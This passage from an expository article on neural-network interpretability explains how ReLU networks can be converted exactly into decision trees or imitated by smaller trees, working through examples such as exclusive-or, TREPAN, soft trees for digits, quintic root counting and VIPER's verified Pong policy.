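This states the function but doesn't follow the network's steps. A description of the steps would mention the sum, the second unit's threshold of 1 and the double subtraction. Filan's first condition requires that kind of description, because the pieces have to fit back into the network.

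Filan wanted this mainly for situations that developers can't test in advance. A readable account of one decision, such as a path through a tree, doesn't show how the model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. He therefore accepted that a small decision tree would meet his standard, while a large one might not. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) similarly describes the aim of mechanistic interpretability as completely specifying a network's computation, potentially as explicitly as pseudocode does.

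The main worry is that the pseudocode might be unreadable too. One early reader of Filan's post, a programmer, pointed out that writing new code is often easier than understanding somebody else's, especially when the author wasn't aiming for clarity. Training a powerful network only for performance might produce so many modules and interactions that no team could understand them, even if a tool wrote them down faithfully. Training it for clarity as well would be harder, because people would have to judge the clarity, and performance would probably suffer.

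Another critic worried about the cost even if large networks turned out to have neat modules. The work of understanding them might then grow only in proportion to their size, but that could still make an understood network a hundred times as expensive as an ordinary one. He added that probably nobody understands how a laptop loads a web page down to the individual logic gates, although people designed every part of the laptop to be understandable.

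Filan acknowledged that the project might fail. He thought few people had seriously tried it, so nobody knew how difficult it was. He hoped to find a fairly simple quantity that could be added to the training objective to make networks easier to take apart. His proposal also lets developers alter a trained network to make it easier to describe, provided that it performs about as well as before and that they deploy the altered version.

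## The same network converted exactly into a tree

One can also write the exclusive-or network as a decision tree, exactly and with only a few lines of arithmetic. Call a ReLU unit on when its sum is positive and off otherwise. The record of which units are on for a given input is the *activation pattern*. Both units of this network depend on the same sum, s = x₁ + x₂. The first is on when s exceeds 0, and the second when s exceeds 1. For any fixed pattern, the ReLUs drop out of the output h₁ − 2h₂ and leave a plain formula:

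| First unit | Second unit | When this happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | s ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 < s ≤ 1 | s |
| on | on | s > 1 | s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s |
| off | on | never | −2(s − 1) |

The last pattern is impossible, because no number is both at most 0 and greater than 1. The other three become the leaves of a tree:

```
x1 + x2 > 0?
 ├─ no ─── 0
 └─ yes ── x1 + x2 > 1?
            ├─ no ─── x1 + x2
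            └─ yes ── 2 - (x1 + x2)
```

For the input (1, 1), the sum is 2, both answers are "yes", and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. The tree also matches the network on inputs the weights were not chosen to handle, such as (2, 1), for which both give −1.

Unlike the weather tree, this tree has formulas in its leaves instead of fixed answers, and each of its tests is a *multivariate split*, which compares a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold. Tests on single inputs could only approximate the diagonal line x₁ + x₂ = 1 with a staircase.

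The conversion removes some of the arbitrariness in the weights. The version of the network with swapped and rescaled units has the tests 0.4s − 0.4 > 0 and 2.5s > 0, which simplify to s > 1 and s > 0. Its tree has the same three regions and formulas as the original tree, with the tests in a different order. The tree for the other exclusive-or network, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), has a single test, x₁ > x₂, and its output is the larger input minus the smaller. The trees make it obvious that this network and the first compute different functions.

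### Networks with more layers

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, derive the conversion for networks of any depth. Suppose the activation pattern is fixed. Let Aᵢ be a matrix with a 1 on its diagonal for every unit of layer i that is on and 0 everywhere else. Applying ReLU to the layer's sums then has the same effect as multiplying them by Aᵢ, so the whole network becomes a product of matrices. To include the biases, one appends a constant 1 to the input, as in the tensor diagram. Monke and colleagues multiply the matrices layer by layer into *effective weight matrices*:

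D₀ = W₀

Dᵢ = Wᵢ Aᵢ Dᵢ₋₁

Row j of Dᵢ₋₁ contains the weight of each original input in the sum for unit j of layer i, with all the earlier layers multiplied out. The tree's test for that unit is whether this row times the input is greater than 0. The last effective matrix gives the formula in the leaf.

When both units of the exclusive-or network are on, A₁ changes nothing, and the product is the row (−1, −1, 2), or 2 − x₁ − x₂. Ignoring the ReLU earlier gave the same formula, which was right for only three of the four inputs. The tree shows that the formula is valid exactly when s is at least 1.

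Each unit adds one level to the tree, and in later layers the same unit can require a different test on every branch. Suppose we add a layer containing the unit ReLU(y − 0.5), where y is the output of the exclusive-or network. On the branch where y = 0, this unit is always off. Where y = s, the tree tests whether s is above 0.5, and where y = 2 − s, it tests whether s is below 1.5.

The idea is older than this derivation. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) presented an exact algorithm, EC-DT, for ReLU networks that sort inputs into classes, and an approximate one that gives simpler trees. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) claimed the equivalence for every network with any activation function. For smooth activation functions, this holds only if a single unit can have infinitely many branches, because a curve has no straight pieces. Aytekin concedes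 that this might not be useful. Monke and colleagues showed how to handle biases and added proofs for convolutional and recurrent networks, though their program handles only fully connected ones. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (Seidel and Borghoff, 2025) builds a tree differently, by tracing the activations that each combination of symbolic inputs causes.

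### A network trained to square numbers

Aytekin trained a small network to compute y = x² from 5,000 examples with x between −2.5 and 2.5. It had two hidden layers of two units each and used leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor (here 0.3) instead of replacing them with 0 as ReLU does. Each unit still has two states, so the conversion works the same way, and the four units give a tree with 16 leaves.

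Most of these leaves are unreachable. After the answer "yes" to "is x below −1.16?", for instance, the tree goes on to test whether x is below 0.32, which it must be. Deleting such tests leaves five regions:

| Input | Output of the network |
|---|---|
| x below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| x above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

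The tree is easy to read, and it exposes faults that would be hard to see in the weights. Aytekin points out that the regions aren't symmetric around zero, so the network did not learn that x and −x have the same square. The outer formulas also continue as straight lines forever. At x = 2 the network gives 4.11, which is close, but at x = 5 it gives 14.52 instead of 25. The output is also negative between about −0.12 and 0.21, although a square can't be negative.

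A second network of the same size classified points from two half-moon shapes in the plane. Its tree divides the plane into regions with one class each, and some of those regions contain no training data, so the network's answers there have no support in the data. The trees also needed less computation than the networks. For an average half-moon input, the tree needs 8.2 additions and multiplications, while the network needs 25. But the tree has to store 39 numbers, compared with the network's 15, because it keeps a separate set of weights for each route.

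### How fast the tree grows

A layer of 32 units has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations of on and off. A tree with a branch for each would be hopeless, but with few inputs most of the combinations can't occur. With two inputs, each unit in the first layer switches on along a straight line in the plane. Two crossing lines make four regions. A third line can cross both of them, which cuts it into three pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. Three lines therefore make at most seven regions, although three units have eight combinations of on and off. (The exclusive-or network has three regions and not four because its two lines are parallel.)

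Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, use the general form of this bound. For n units and d inputs, the number of regions is at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For 32 units and two inputs this is 1 + 32 + 496 = 529. More inputs quickly weaken the bound:

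| Number of inputs | Most regions that 32 units can make |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33 |
| 2 | 529 |
| 4 | 41,449 |
| 10 | about 108 million |
| 32 or more | about 4.3 billion |

The network for 28-by-28-pixel digits has 784 inputs, so the bound doesn't rule out any of the on/off patterns of its 32 units. Each extra layer can split every existing region again, so the maximum counts multiply. Two layers of 32 units on two inputs can make up to 529 × 529 = 279,841 regions, which is a large number but far smaller than the 2⁶⁴ possible on/off patterns of 64 units.

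### Building only the branches that data reach

Monke and colleagues avoid this growth by leaving out most of the tree. Their program, RENTT, runs a dataset through the network, records the activation patterns that occur, and creates nodes only for those. A dataset of 1,000 examples produces at most 1,000 patterns, even if the network allows more.

Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with EC-DT on three small datasets, about irises, diabetes and cars, and fitted curves to the results for the larger networks in each test. According to these curves, doubling the number of hidden units multiplies RENTT's running time by less than three and EC-DT's by about half a million. It multiplies memory use by between three and four for RENTT and by about 400 for EC-DT. They extended the curves to 10,000 hidden units, where RENTT would need between 3 and 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, while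 EC-DT would need about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years.

The last figure means little because EC-DT hit hardware limits on all but small networks. RENTT's slow growth is more believable, but much of it is due to the small datasets. The largest of the three has 1,728 examples, which limits the number of leaves regardless of network size.

The trees themselves vary enormously in size:

| Task | Hidden units | Nodes in RENTT's tree |
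|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of a number | 8 + 4 | 39 |
| Weighted sum of three numbers | 8 + 4 | 48 |
| Wine quality | 8 + 4 | 68 |
| Iris species | 8 + 4 | 114 |
| House prices in California | 8 + 4 | 159 |
| Car ratings | 8 + 4 | 398 |
| Type of forest cover | 64 + 32 | 7,638,684 |

The trees in the top two rows are larger than necessary. A tree needs only one test to compute an absolute value and none to compute a weighted sum. The extra nodes reflect the particular way the network computes each function. In the bottom row, a network with about 5,800 weights and biases becomes a tree with more than seven million nodes, and each test combines up to 54 inputs.

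Leaving out branches also means that the tree is exact only for inputs whose branches were kept. Suppose somebody builds the exclusive-or tree from the inputs (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) only. All three have a positive sum, so the tree gets no leaf for s ≤ 0 and can't classify the input (0, 0). RENTT can add a missing branch later, but only if the user has kept the original network to compute it from. Monke and colleagues report that every tree was as accurate as its network, but they built the branches from the training and test data together, so no test input could have lacked a branch. They mention a safer alternative, removing only the patterns that no input could produce. The tree would then be exact for every input, but it would take much more time and memory to build.

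### Does the tree make the network interpretable?

Aytekin presents the equivalence as a step towards making black-box networks understandable. The mathematics is right, and the squaring network is clearly easier to read as a tree than as weights. But a converted network usually lacks the short paths and familiar questions that the word "tree" suggests.

In the tree for the digit classifier with 32 hidden units, a full path has 32 tests, each checking whether a weighted sum of 784 pixels is positive. The leaf then holds ten formulas over the same pixels, one per digit. Following one path by hand takes up to 32,928 multiplications, whereas running the network takes 25,408, so the tree is harder to simulate than the network. Aytekin's trees saved arithmetic because they had only one or two inputs. The tests also have no more meaning than the network's units, since each test only checks whether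 a particular unit is on.

Monke and colleagues write that the trees are too complex to understand, and they summarize them as feature importances, which measure how much each input matters. They distinguish an input's *effect*, which is its weight in the leaf's formula, from its *contribution*, which is that weight times the input's value. For a single prediction, these numbers are exact and easy to check. On the input (1, 0), the exclusive-or tree uses the formula x₁ + x₂, so x₁ has an effect of 1 and contributes 1. On (1, 1), the formula is 2 − x₁ − x₂, so x₁ has an effect of −1 and contributes −1.

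Summaries of the whole model lose much more. Monke and colleagues calculate an input's global effect by averaging its effects over the regions. In the exclusive-or tree, the effects of x₁ in the three leaves are 0, 1 and −1, so its global effect is 0. The global effect of x₂ is also 0, even though the output depends only on these two inputs. The global contribution is more informative because it averages absolute values and comes to 0.5 for each input, but a reader can't tell from two equal scores that the function is exclusive or.

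Monke and colleagues also use their importances as a "ground truth" for judging popular methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate importance by varying a model's inputs and observing its output. The disagreements were often several times as large as the importances themselves. Some of this comes from different definitions of importance. RENTT's contributions measure each input from zero, while SHAP measures from the model's average behaviour, and this difference accounted for most of the gap with SHAP on the simplest test functions. Even with a model's exact weights, a user still has to choose which definition fits their question. Monke and colleagues did not test whether their importances help people, and they suggest a user study as future work.

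Within each leaf's region, the network is exactly a linear model, so raising an input by one unit changes the output by a known amount until the input crosses into another region. This is useful when the regions are few and large, as in the squaring example, but less so when there are millions, because most would apply to hardly any inputs.

### Small controllers

Conversion is most clearly useful for controllers, which are programs that repeatedly read the state of a machine and choose an action. Many have only a few inputs, so the number of regions stays manageable. Chang and colleagues converted networks for two standard simulated tasks. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Its controller receives the car's position and velocity and chooses between accelerating left, idling and accelerating right. In CartPole, the controller receives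 four numbers and pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright.

The algorithm adds a question only if it divides the inputs that can still reach that point. It checks whether any of those inputs turn the next unit on and whether any turn it off. Each check is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly. Once the state of every unit is settled, further questions compare the outputs until one action has the largest output throughout the region, so each leaf holds an action rather than a formula.

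Their worked example has one hidden unit, h = ReLU(v), where v is the second of two inputs. The three outputs are 0.001, 0 and h, and the controller picks the action with the largest output. If v is at most 0, h is 0 and the first action wins. If v is positive, the first action still wins up to 0.001, and above that the third one does:

```
v > 0?
 ├─ no ─── action 1
 └─ yes ── v > 0.001?
            ├─ no ─── action 1
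            └─ yes ── action 3
```

The top question is unnecessary because the test v > 0.001 determines the action on its own. If v is the mountain car's velocity and the actions are left, idle and right, the controller accelerates in the direction the car is already moving, except when v is very close to zero. A person can read and understand this tree, mainly because the network was tiny and its input had a name.

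Chang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, layers and actions, the size of the tree grows only as a power of the layers' width. The exponent increases with the number of inputs. In their experiments, the trees for CartPole, which has more inputs, grew faster than those for MountainCar. All the conversions took less than a minute.

These trees are meant for a computer to analyze. Chang and colleagues wanted to prove, for example, that the car reaches the hilltop from every starting position in a given range, which no number of test drives can establish. A proof over many time steps needs a copy of the controller for each step. In a network, every ReLU adds an intermediate quantity to each copy, while a tree connects the inputs directly to the action. Within 60,000 seconds, the solver could handle 38 steps for a one-unit MountainCar network and 64 for the equivalent tree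 with three leaves. For CartPole, it could not get past ten steps with either form.

Chang and colleagues then switched to a method that advances a step or two at a time and puts a slightly oversized box around all the states the system could be in. This let them check 200 steps of MountainCar and 25 of CartPole. Using the tree in place of the network made the check up to 21 times faster for MountainCar and up to twice as fast for CartPole.

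The tree is slower at choosing actions when the network has many layers, so Chang and colleagues suggest running the network in the machine and using the tree only for the proof. This requires the conversion to be exact. If the tree differed from the network in even a small region, the car might enter that region, where the proof would not apply.

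## Trees trained to imitate a network

Exactly converted trees grow to whatever size the network requires. Imitation gives up some fidelity in exchange for a tree of limited size.

### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, presented a program called TREPAN in the mid-1990s. According to Li, Song and colleagues (2022), who surveyed three decades of work on combining networks with trees, TREPAN was the first to extract a decision tree by treating the network purely as a black box.

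TREPAN replaces every label in the network's training data with the network's prediction. It then grows a tree from the top, as ID3 does, but it can query the network at any point. This helps because ordinary tree programs run short of data lower in the tree. Of 300 patients, perhaps 20 reach a question four levels deep, which is often too few to choose a good question. If the answers so far are "over 60" and "no chest pain", TREPAN generates more patients with those two properties, draws their other features at random from each feature's distribution in the training data, and has the network classify them. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples, real or generated, to choose each question.

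Because TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, some generated patients will combine values that never occur together in real people. Some of the tree's few questions may then be used to match the network in cases that don't matter.

TREPAN can also use *m-of-n* tests, which pass if at least m of n listed conditions hold. An ordinary tree needs 462 leaves to represent a clinic's policy of referring patients with at least five of ten symptoms, but a single m-of-n test can represent the same policy. To build such a test, TREPAN finds the best single condition, then keeps adding conditions as long as each addition better separates the network's answers. With each addition, it either keeps m the same or raises it by one.

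ID3 finishes every branch, but TREPAN has a limited number of questions to spend, so it always expands the leaf with the highest value of

(share of inputs that reach the leaf) × (1 − fidelity at the leaf)

Suppose 40% of inputs reach one leaf, where the tree agrees with the network 90% of the time, and 10% reach another, where it agrees only half the time. The tree and network disagree on 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 of all inputs at the first leaf and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 at the second, so TREPAN expands the second. It does not expand a leaf once it is very likely that the network gives nearly all inputs there the same answer. In the experiments, TREPAN stopped growing the tree at 15 questions.

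Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets. For comparison, they also grew trees from the true labels with C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3.

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a kind of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
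| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees predicted the true labels better than the C4.5 trees on every task, although the difference was not statistically significant for promoters. The m-of-n tests alone can't explain this, because another program that used them but learned from the true labels did worse than TREPAN on every task. Some of TREPAN's advantage seems to come from imitating the networks.

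The trees were also small, with 9 to 12 questions on average. For protein-coding DNA, C4.5 used 155 questions, while TREPAN used 10, with 36 conditions in total. On the other tasks, TREPAN used fewer questions than C4.5 but more conditions. Craven and Shavlik used size as a proxy for comprehensibility and did not test the trees on readers.

The promoter tree disagreed with the network on 14.3% of the sequences. There are only two possible answers, so exactly one model was right whenever they disagreed. Their accuracies imply that only the network was right on about 9% of all sequences, and only the tree on about 6%. On that 6%, the tree predicted the correct answer but misdescribed the network's behavior.

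Li and colleagues note that the original TREPAN handles only classification and that m-of-n tests become awkward when there are many inputs. Several later programs went back to ordinary tests. Li and colleagues think typical trees can no longer approximate modern deep networks, because such trees can't express complicated enough functions.

### A soft tree for handwritten digits

Frosst and Hinton (2017) used a more flexible kind of tree in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*. They thought it wise to give up on explaining a deep network through its hidden units. Instead, they proposed replacing the network with a tree that reproduces its function "but works in a completely different way".

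Their main task was to recognise handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images. Every question in the tree has a *filter*, a list of 784 weights with one for each pixel, and a bias. The tree multiplies the image by the filter and turns the result into a probability of going right:

p(x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A large positive sum gives a probability near 1, a large negative sum gives a probability near 0, and a sum of 0 gives a probability of one half. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for each of the ten digits. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along its path. The tree predicts from the most probable leaf alone. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but explaining a single prediction would then require including every filter in the tree.

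Frosst and Hinton say that a prediction is explained by the filters on the path to the chosen leaf and the direction taken at each. But the path alone doesn't always show why that leaf was chosen. Suppose the first filter gives 55% to the left branch and 45% to the right. On the left, the next filter splits the probability evenly, so each leaf gets 27.5%. On the right, the next filter splits it 90 to 10, so one leaf gets 40.5% and is chosen, even though the first filter gave the left branch the higher probability. Frosst and Hinton multiplied the sums by a constant to push the probabilities towards 0 and 1, which should make such cases less common.

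A hard yes-or-no question gives gradient descent nothing to work with, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the answer as it was. The soft questions change smoothly, so gradient descent can adjust all the filters and leaves at once. For an image x with target probabilities T, the training loss is

L(x) = −Σ P(leaf | x) · Σ T(digit) · log Q(digit | leaf)

where the first sum runs over the leaves, the second over the digits, and Q holds the probabilities stored in the leaf. (The formula printed in the paper contains a further logarithm, which would apply to a negative number. This version follows the description in its text.) An extra penalty pushes each question to send about half the images each way, since otherwise some questions sent nearly everything down one branch and stopped learning.

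With ordinary labels, T is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest. In *distillation*, T also includes the network's output probabilities. For a 3 whose ends nearly meet, the network might give 85% to 3 and 14% to 8, so the tree learns from one image that the image resembles both digits. This information is useful low in the tree, where data are scarce. A tree with eight questions per path has 256 leaves, so the 60,000 training images average about 234 per leaf.

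| Model | Test accuracy | Errors per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.21% | 79 |
| Soft tree trained on labels | 94.45% | 555 |
| Soft tree trained with the network's probabilities | 96.76% | 324 |

Distillation removed about 40% of the tree's errors, but the distilled tree still made four times as many as the network. Frosst and Hinton don't report how often the distilled tree and the network agreed, but the accuracies imply a fidelity between about 96.0% and 97.5%. The network made only 79 errors, and the tree could reproduce all or none of them within that range. So despite the apparently high fidelity, somebody who wanted to know why the network misreads certain digits could not rely on this tree.

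A filter is unreadable as a list of 784 numbers, but it can be quite clear as a picture with bright pixels for positive weights and dark pixels for negative ones. Frosst and Hinton print a smaller tree in which one question near the bottom only has to separate 3 from 8. Its filter detects ink in the two places where a stroke would close the open ends of a 3, and most people would describe the difference between the digits the same way. This is much easier to understand than the question about a single pixel in the raw-pixel tree.

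The filter is easy to name partly because only two digits are left at that point in the tree, and the reader knows which two. The top filter has to divide ten digits into two groups, and there may be no ordinary word for the difference between, say, {0, 2, 3, 5, 6} and {1, 4, 7, 8, 9}. A picture also shows only the rough shape of a filter. To calculate a prediction exactly, a person would have to do 6,272 multiplications just for the eight filters on one path, which would take nearly nine hours at five seconds each. The soft tree can therefore be partly decomposable without being simulatable.

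Filters over other kinds of data may not form a picture, so Frosst and Hinton chose mostly spatial data. For the board game Connect 4, where the task is to predict the result from a position, distillation raised the tree's accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60%. The top filter separates games with pieces at the edges from games with pieces in the centre, which a player could find informative. They also tried a dataset that describes printed letters by numerical measurements, so its filters can't be viewed as images. Distillation raised the tree's accuracy on this dataset from 78.0% to only 81.0%, while the networks reached 95.9%.

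### Counting the real roots of a polynomial

Polynomials make a cleaner test than handwritten digits because mathematicians worked out the right variables for polynomials long ago, while nobody knows the ideal variables for digits. In *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification*, Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub (2026) trained models to predict from a polynomial's coefficients how many real roots it has, meaning how many times its curve crosses the horizontal axis.

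A quadratic ax² + bx + c has real roots exactly when b² − 4ac is at least 0. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub gave a decision tree the ratio b²/ac as its only input. It classified every quadratic correctly, with a threshold near 4. This is what the formula predicts when ac is positive, because dividing b² ≥ 4ac by ac gives b²/ac ≥ 4. When ac is negative, the roots are always real but the ratio is at most 0, so a perfect tree needs a second threshold there:

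```
b²/ac > 0?
 ├─ no ─── real roots
 └─ yes ── b²/ac ≥ 4?
            ├─ yes ── real roots
            └─ no ─── no real roots
```

This ignores the special case where a or c is 0. For cubics, a similar ratio again gave 100% accuracy, with a learned threshold of 3.999 compared with the theoretical value of 4.

A tree that uses only the coefficients a, b and c would have to approximate the curved surface b² = 4ac with boxes, as it approximates a diagonal line with a staircase. The same function takes two questions with a different set of variables, but any number of questions with a, b and c.

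Quintics, whose highest power is x⁵, are harder. No general formula gives their roots using only arithmetic and radicals, although older methods can count the real roots. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub generated 40,000 quintics with coefficients between −10 and 10 and tested how well models could predict from the coefficients alone whether a quintic has one, three or five real roots. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on the three classes, for which guessing gives 33%. Neural networks reached 84.3% and decision trees 59.9%.

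Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub then computed 63 further features from classical mathematics. One of them, Crit8, counts how often the curve's height changes sign from one turning point to the next. Each change means that the curve crosses the axis between those two points. With Crit8, the trees reached 84.2% and the networks 89.9%.

To find out what a network had learned, they trained one on all 63 features and trained a tree on its answers. The tree agreed with the network on 98.9% of new polynomials. Crit8 accounted for 97.5% of the importance of all its inputs, and the best tree amounted to this:

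```
no sign changes: one real root
one sign change: three real roots
two or more sign changes: five real roots
```

The rule is short enough to check by hand, and it is slightly wrong. Crit8 does not count crossings to the left of the first turning point or to the right of the last. Suppose a curve crosses the axis three times and then dips towards it without touching it. Its heights at the four turning points have the signs +, −, +, +, which change twice, so the rule predicts five real roots when there are three. Five distinct real roots always give +, −, +, −, so requiring three sign changes would identify these curves without error. The rule would still be wrong about some curves with one sign change, such as −, −, +, +, which have only one real root.

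The tree also had a lower balanced accuracy than its network, 84.6% against 87.0%. But a tree trained on the true labels with the same 63 features reached only 68.2%, so imitation helped here, as it did with TREPAN.

People supplied Crit8 as an input, including to the network in the distillation, so the experiment doesn't show that a network working from raw coefficients discovers it. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub think the networks learn smooth approximations of the boundaries between classes, but they did not examine the networks' internal activations. A program that searches for formulas rediscovered the rule for quadratics in two of five attempts, so people don't always have to supply the right variable. It failed completely on quartics (polynomials up to x⁴) and did poorly on quintics.

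Another group of features came from Sturm sequences, a nineteenth-century method that gives the exact number of real roots as the difference between two counts of sign changes. A tree given both counts should be almost perfect, but the trees with these features reached only 62.1%. The features may have been computed incorrectly, so the study's ranking of the classical methods is less reliable than its results for Crit8.

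Training a tree on the network's own intermediate values doesn't necessarily help either. In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) grew trees over the activations of a digit-recognising network and kept the best rule for each digit and for several groups of digits. When a rule applied, it was right 99.6% of the time on average, but it caught only 60% of the images it should have. The rules averaged 23 conditions. The rule for the digit 7 has 27, and it first tests whether unit 86 in one layer exceeds 14.47. Such a rule has the same form as the rearrest list, but unit 86 has no known meaning.

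### When a small tree exists

A poor imitation might mean that the training procedure missed a good small tree, or that none exists. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study the second possibility. They fix a function with yes-or-no answers, such as a network's classifications, and a set of tests that the tree may use. They then ask how many questions per path the tree needs in order to be wrong on at most a share ε of the inputs, whatever distribution the inputs come from. They prove that exactly one of three cases holds:

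- *The function is not approximable.* For some distributions, no tree gets below a certain error, however large it is.
- *The function is approximable but not interpretable.* A good enough tree always exists, but no limit on its depth that depends only on ε works for every distribution.
- *The function is uniformly interpretable.* Some fixed number of questions per path is enough for every distribution and every ε above 0.

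Their example is a function that is "yes" inside a disk in the plane and "no" outside it. If the tests can only use a point's horizontal position, no tree can tell a point in the disk from a point outside it that is directly above, so the disk isn't approximable. If the tests can use any straight line, a tree can approximate the disk with a polygon. But the polygon needs more and more sides as the inputs concentrate closer to the edge, so the disk is approximable but not interpretable.

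If no inputs fall in a thin ring just outside the disk, any polygon whose edge stays inside the ring classifies every input correctly. For a disk of radius 1 and a ring of width 0.1, a regular octagon fits, so eight questions are always enough and the disk is now uniformly interpretable.

Whether a quadratic ax² + bx + c has real roots is another function whose interpretability depends on which tests the tree can use. If every test compares one coefficient with a threshold, the function is approximable but not interpretable, because the inputs can be concentrated along the curved boundary. If the tests can use b²/ac, two tests are enough for any distribution of inputs.

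Bressan and colleagues prove that there are no functions in between, whose trees need to grow slowly as ε shrinks, provided the set of tests is simple in a technical sense (it has a finite VC dimension, which means that the tests can't sort arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way). Suppose first that for every distribution, some tree with at most d questions per path is right at least 60% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. Then there is a weighted collection of such trees in which, on each input, the trees that are right hold at least 60% of the weight. A majority vote over enough trees from the collection is therefore almost always right, and the number of trees doesn't depend on ε. One large tree can carry out the vote by asking each tree's questions in turn. If instead no such d exists, one can mix the hardest distributions into a single one that requires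 trees deeper than any proposed limit.

A function can meet the theorem's definition of interpretable even if its tree is too large for a person to read. If the vote takes 50 trees with three tests per path, for example, the combined tree has up to 150 tests per path, which is still a constant. When there are finitely many yes-or-no inputs, every function is uniformly interpretable, since a tree can test all of them. For images of 784 black or white pixels, the guaranteed depth could be 784. Bressan and colleagues also leave aside how to find the trees. The theory's practical lesson is mostly about the choice of tests, since changing which tests are allowed can move a function from one case to another.

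### Agreement on rare and unfamiliar inputs

High fidelity can hide disagreements on rare inputs, as it did with the description "approve everybody". Something similar probably happened with the distilled quintic tree. It disagreed with its network on only 1.1% of polynomials, but its balanced accuracy, which weights all classes equally, was 2.4 points lower than the network's. If the disagreements were spread evenly over the classes, the gap could be at most 1.1 points. Each accuracy has a margin of error of just over a point, so this explanation is tentative.

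Fidelity can also fall when inputs differ from the training data. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub tested their models on polynomials with coefficients up to ten times larger than in training. Trees that received the exact algebraic formula as an input still classified every quartic correctly, while the balanced accuracy of networks trained on raw coefficients fell from 95.4% to 83.1%. Because the trees made no mistakes, their agreement with the networks, averaged over the classes, fell by the same amount. These trees were not trained to imitate the networks, but an imitating tree that found the exact formula would lose fidelity in the same way. A reader who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the network follows a rule that holds for coefficients of any size.

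Testing more inputs helps only if someone thinks to include the ones that would reveal a problem. A proof can cover inputs nobody thought to test, as with the converted controllers.

### A tree that provably never loses at Pong

Rare mistakes matter most when each decision affects what happens next. Reinforcement learning trains a controller, or *policy*, through rewards. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama built a program called VIPER to extract trees from neural-network policies, mainly because trees are easy to verify.

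Imitation is harder here because one wrong move can lead the tree into states that the network never visits, for which there are no examples. An earlier method, DAGGER, lets the tree play, records what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches, adds these examples to the data, trains a new tree, and repeats. VIPER does this too, but it also considers how much a mistake would cost. The networks come with an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the value when the network chooses the action. VIPER picks training examples in proportion to

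V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where the minimum is over all actions a. If every action leads to about the same reward, the state hardly counts. If one action lets a balanced pole fall, the state counts for a lot.

Bastani and colleagues prove that fidelity, or plain agreement with the network, can favour the worse of two policies. In their example, a long corridor has a large prize behind a door near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The network walks left and goes through the door. A policy that always walks left agrees with the network at every step except at the door, which it walks past, so it wins nothing. A policy that always walks right disagrees with the network almost everywhere but wins nearly as much. Fidelity ranks the always-left policy higher, and VIPER's measure reverses the order.

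The weighting also makes the trees smaller. On the video game Pong, with inputs such as the ball's position and velocity instead of pixels, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes to match the network's perfect score, and DAGGER's needed 7,967.

Bastani and colleagues had no equations for how the original game moves, so for a full proof they built a simpler Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. A neural network played it perfectly in 50 test games. VIPER extracted a 31-node tree from the network that also played perfectly.

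Bastani and colleagues then checked the tree with Z3, a program that tests whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. The tree divides the states into regions with one action each, and the ball and paddle move according to linear equations, so the game can be written as a long list of linear conditions. They assumed a minimum vertical speed for the ball, which guarantees that it comes down and, if the paddle hits it, goes back up within 40 steps. Z3 searched for a starting state in the upper half of the screen from which the ball would get past the paddle, and found one. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it.

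The network did not lose from that starting state. The tree had copied it well enough to win every test game, but still differed from it in a way that caused this loss. Because the tree was small, Bastani and colleagues could find the region where it chose a bad action. They added one question at the top of the tree to override that action, then used Z3 to prove that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also fixed the problem. Each check took less than five seconds.

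The proof covers only the repaired tree, not the network, and holds only for the simplified game. Bastani and colleagues point out that the network may lose from other starting states nobody has found. A developer who relies on the proof therefore has to run the tree itself.

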